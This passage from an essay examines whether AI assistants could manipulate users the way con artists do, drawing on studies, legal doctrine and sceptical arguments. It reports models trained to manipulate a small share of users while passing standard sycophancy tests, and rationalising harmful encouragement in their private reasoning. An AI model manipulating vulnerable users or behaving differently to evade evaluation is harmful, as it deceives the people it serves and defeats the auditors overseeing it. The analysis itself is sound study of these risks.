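Standard tests can also miss a model that manipulates only some users. Williams and colleagues trained models that targeted 2 percent of users, and these models scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. The tests contained few of the clues that set off the harmful replies. An auditor would have to try the same questions with many kinds of users, including lonely and credulous ones.

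Sharma and colleagues could examine only one conversation at a time. That would miss a long con, in which each day's messages look friendly and only the sequence shows the deception. Linking a person's conversations over several months would reveal more, but it would also give the company the detailed model of the user that people worry about.

### Relationships and intent in law

The doctrine of presumed undue influence could suit a case in which someone confided in an assistant for a year and then made a purchase that made no obvious sense from the company that runs it. The company would have to justify the sale even if nobody there had meant to exploit the buyer. Unlike a con artist who has left town, it would also have an address, assets and perhaps a record of every message.

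But courts use the doctrine to undo transactions, and many of the harms in the Claude study didn't involve one. A court can't set aside a false belief or a broken friendship. The signs of pressure in *Odorizzi* would also be missing, since users usually choose when to open the chat and can close it whenever they like.

Rules that require intent are harder to apply. Carroll and colleagues describe definitions under which a system intends a result if, among other things, it could have acted differently and foresaw that its action would cause the result. Checking this requires knowing what the system predicted, which is hard to extract from a language model. The model's written reasoning may not help. When Williams and colleagues let their manipulative models reason in private before replying, the models almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. The researchers suspect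 that training had distorted the reasoning to fit the rewarded behaviour.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act applies regardless of intent, but only where there is actual or likely harm. Akbulut and colleagues note that researchers can't ethically cause real harm to volunteers, so their experiments have to measure smaller effects, and regulators must judge what those effects would mean outside the laboratory.

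### Is the con artist a misleading comparison?

Those who expect AI to exploit people as con artists do argue mainly from incentives and scale. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that scammers have always needed workers, and that AI removes this limit. Companies also profit when people keep using their products, and the experiment with simulated users shows that manipulation can arise even when only a small group is susceptible. If an AI seriously harmed 2 percent of its users and none of the rest, a study of its average effect might easily miss the harm.

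Sceptics reply that persuasion is harder than this suggests. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation Reloaded?*, argued that people's attention and appetite for false stories are limited, so producing more or better ones changes little. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments on American election campaigns and estimated that contacting voters had, on average, no effect on whom they chose in general elections. Participants in AI experiments, by contrast, have agreed to sit and read, but even then tailoring messages to individuals has added little, and most of the measured change in opinion fades. Competition should help too, since users who feel manipulated can switch assistants, and a company with a reputation to protect has more to lose than a scammer with an invented name.

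The point about attention applies well to unwanted messages from strangers, but less well to an assistant, because the user has already come to it and asked what to do. The election experiments also tested contact from campaigns that voters knew wanted their votes, while rivals argued the other side. In a private chat, nobody argues the other side unless the user invites them to.

Whether competition protects users depends on whether they notice the harm. In Sharma and colleagues' data, conversations in which people had visibly acted against their own judgement, often saying so with regret, got much lower ratings than usual. Those in which people had apparently adopted a false belief got higher ratings than usual. Customers may well leave an assistant that led them to do something they regret, but they have no reason to leave one that has convinced them of something false, such as that their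 neighbours are plotting against them.
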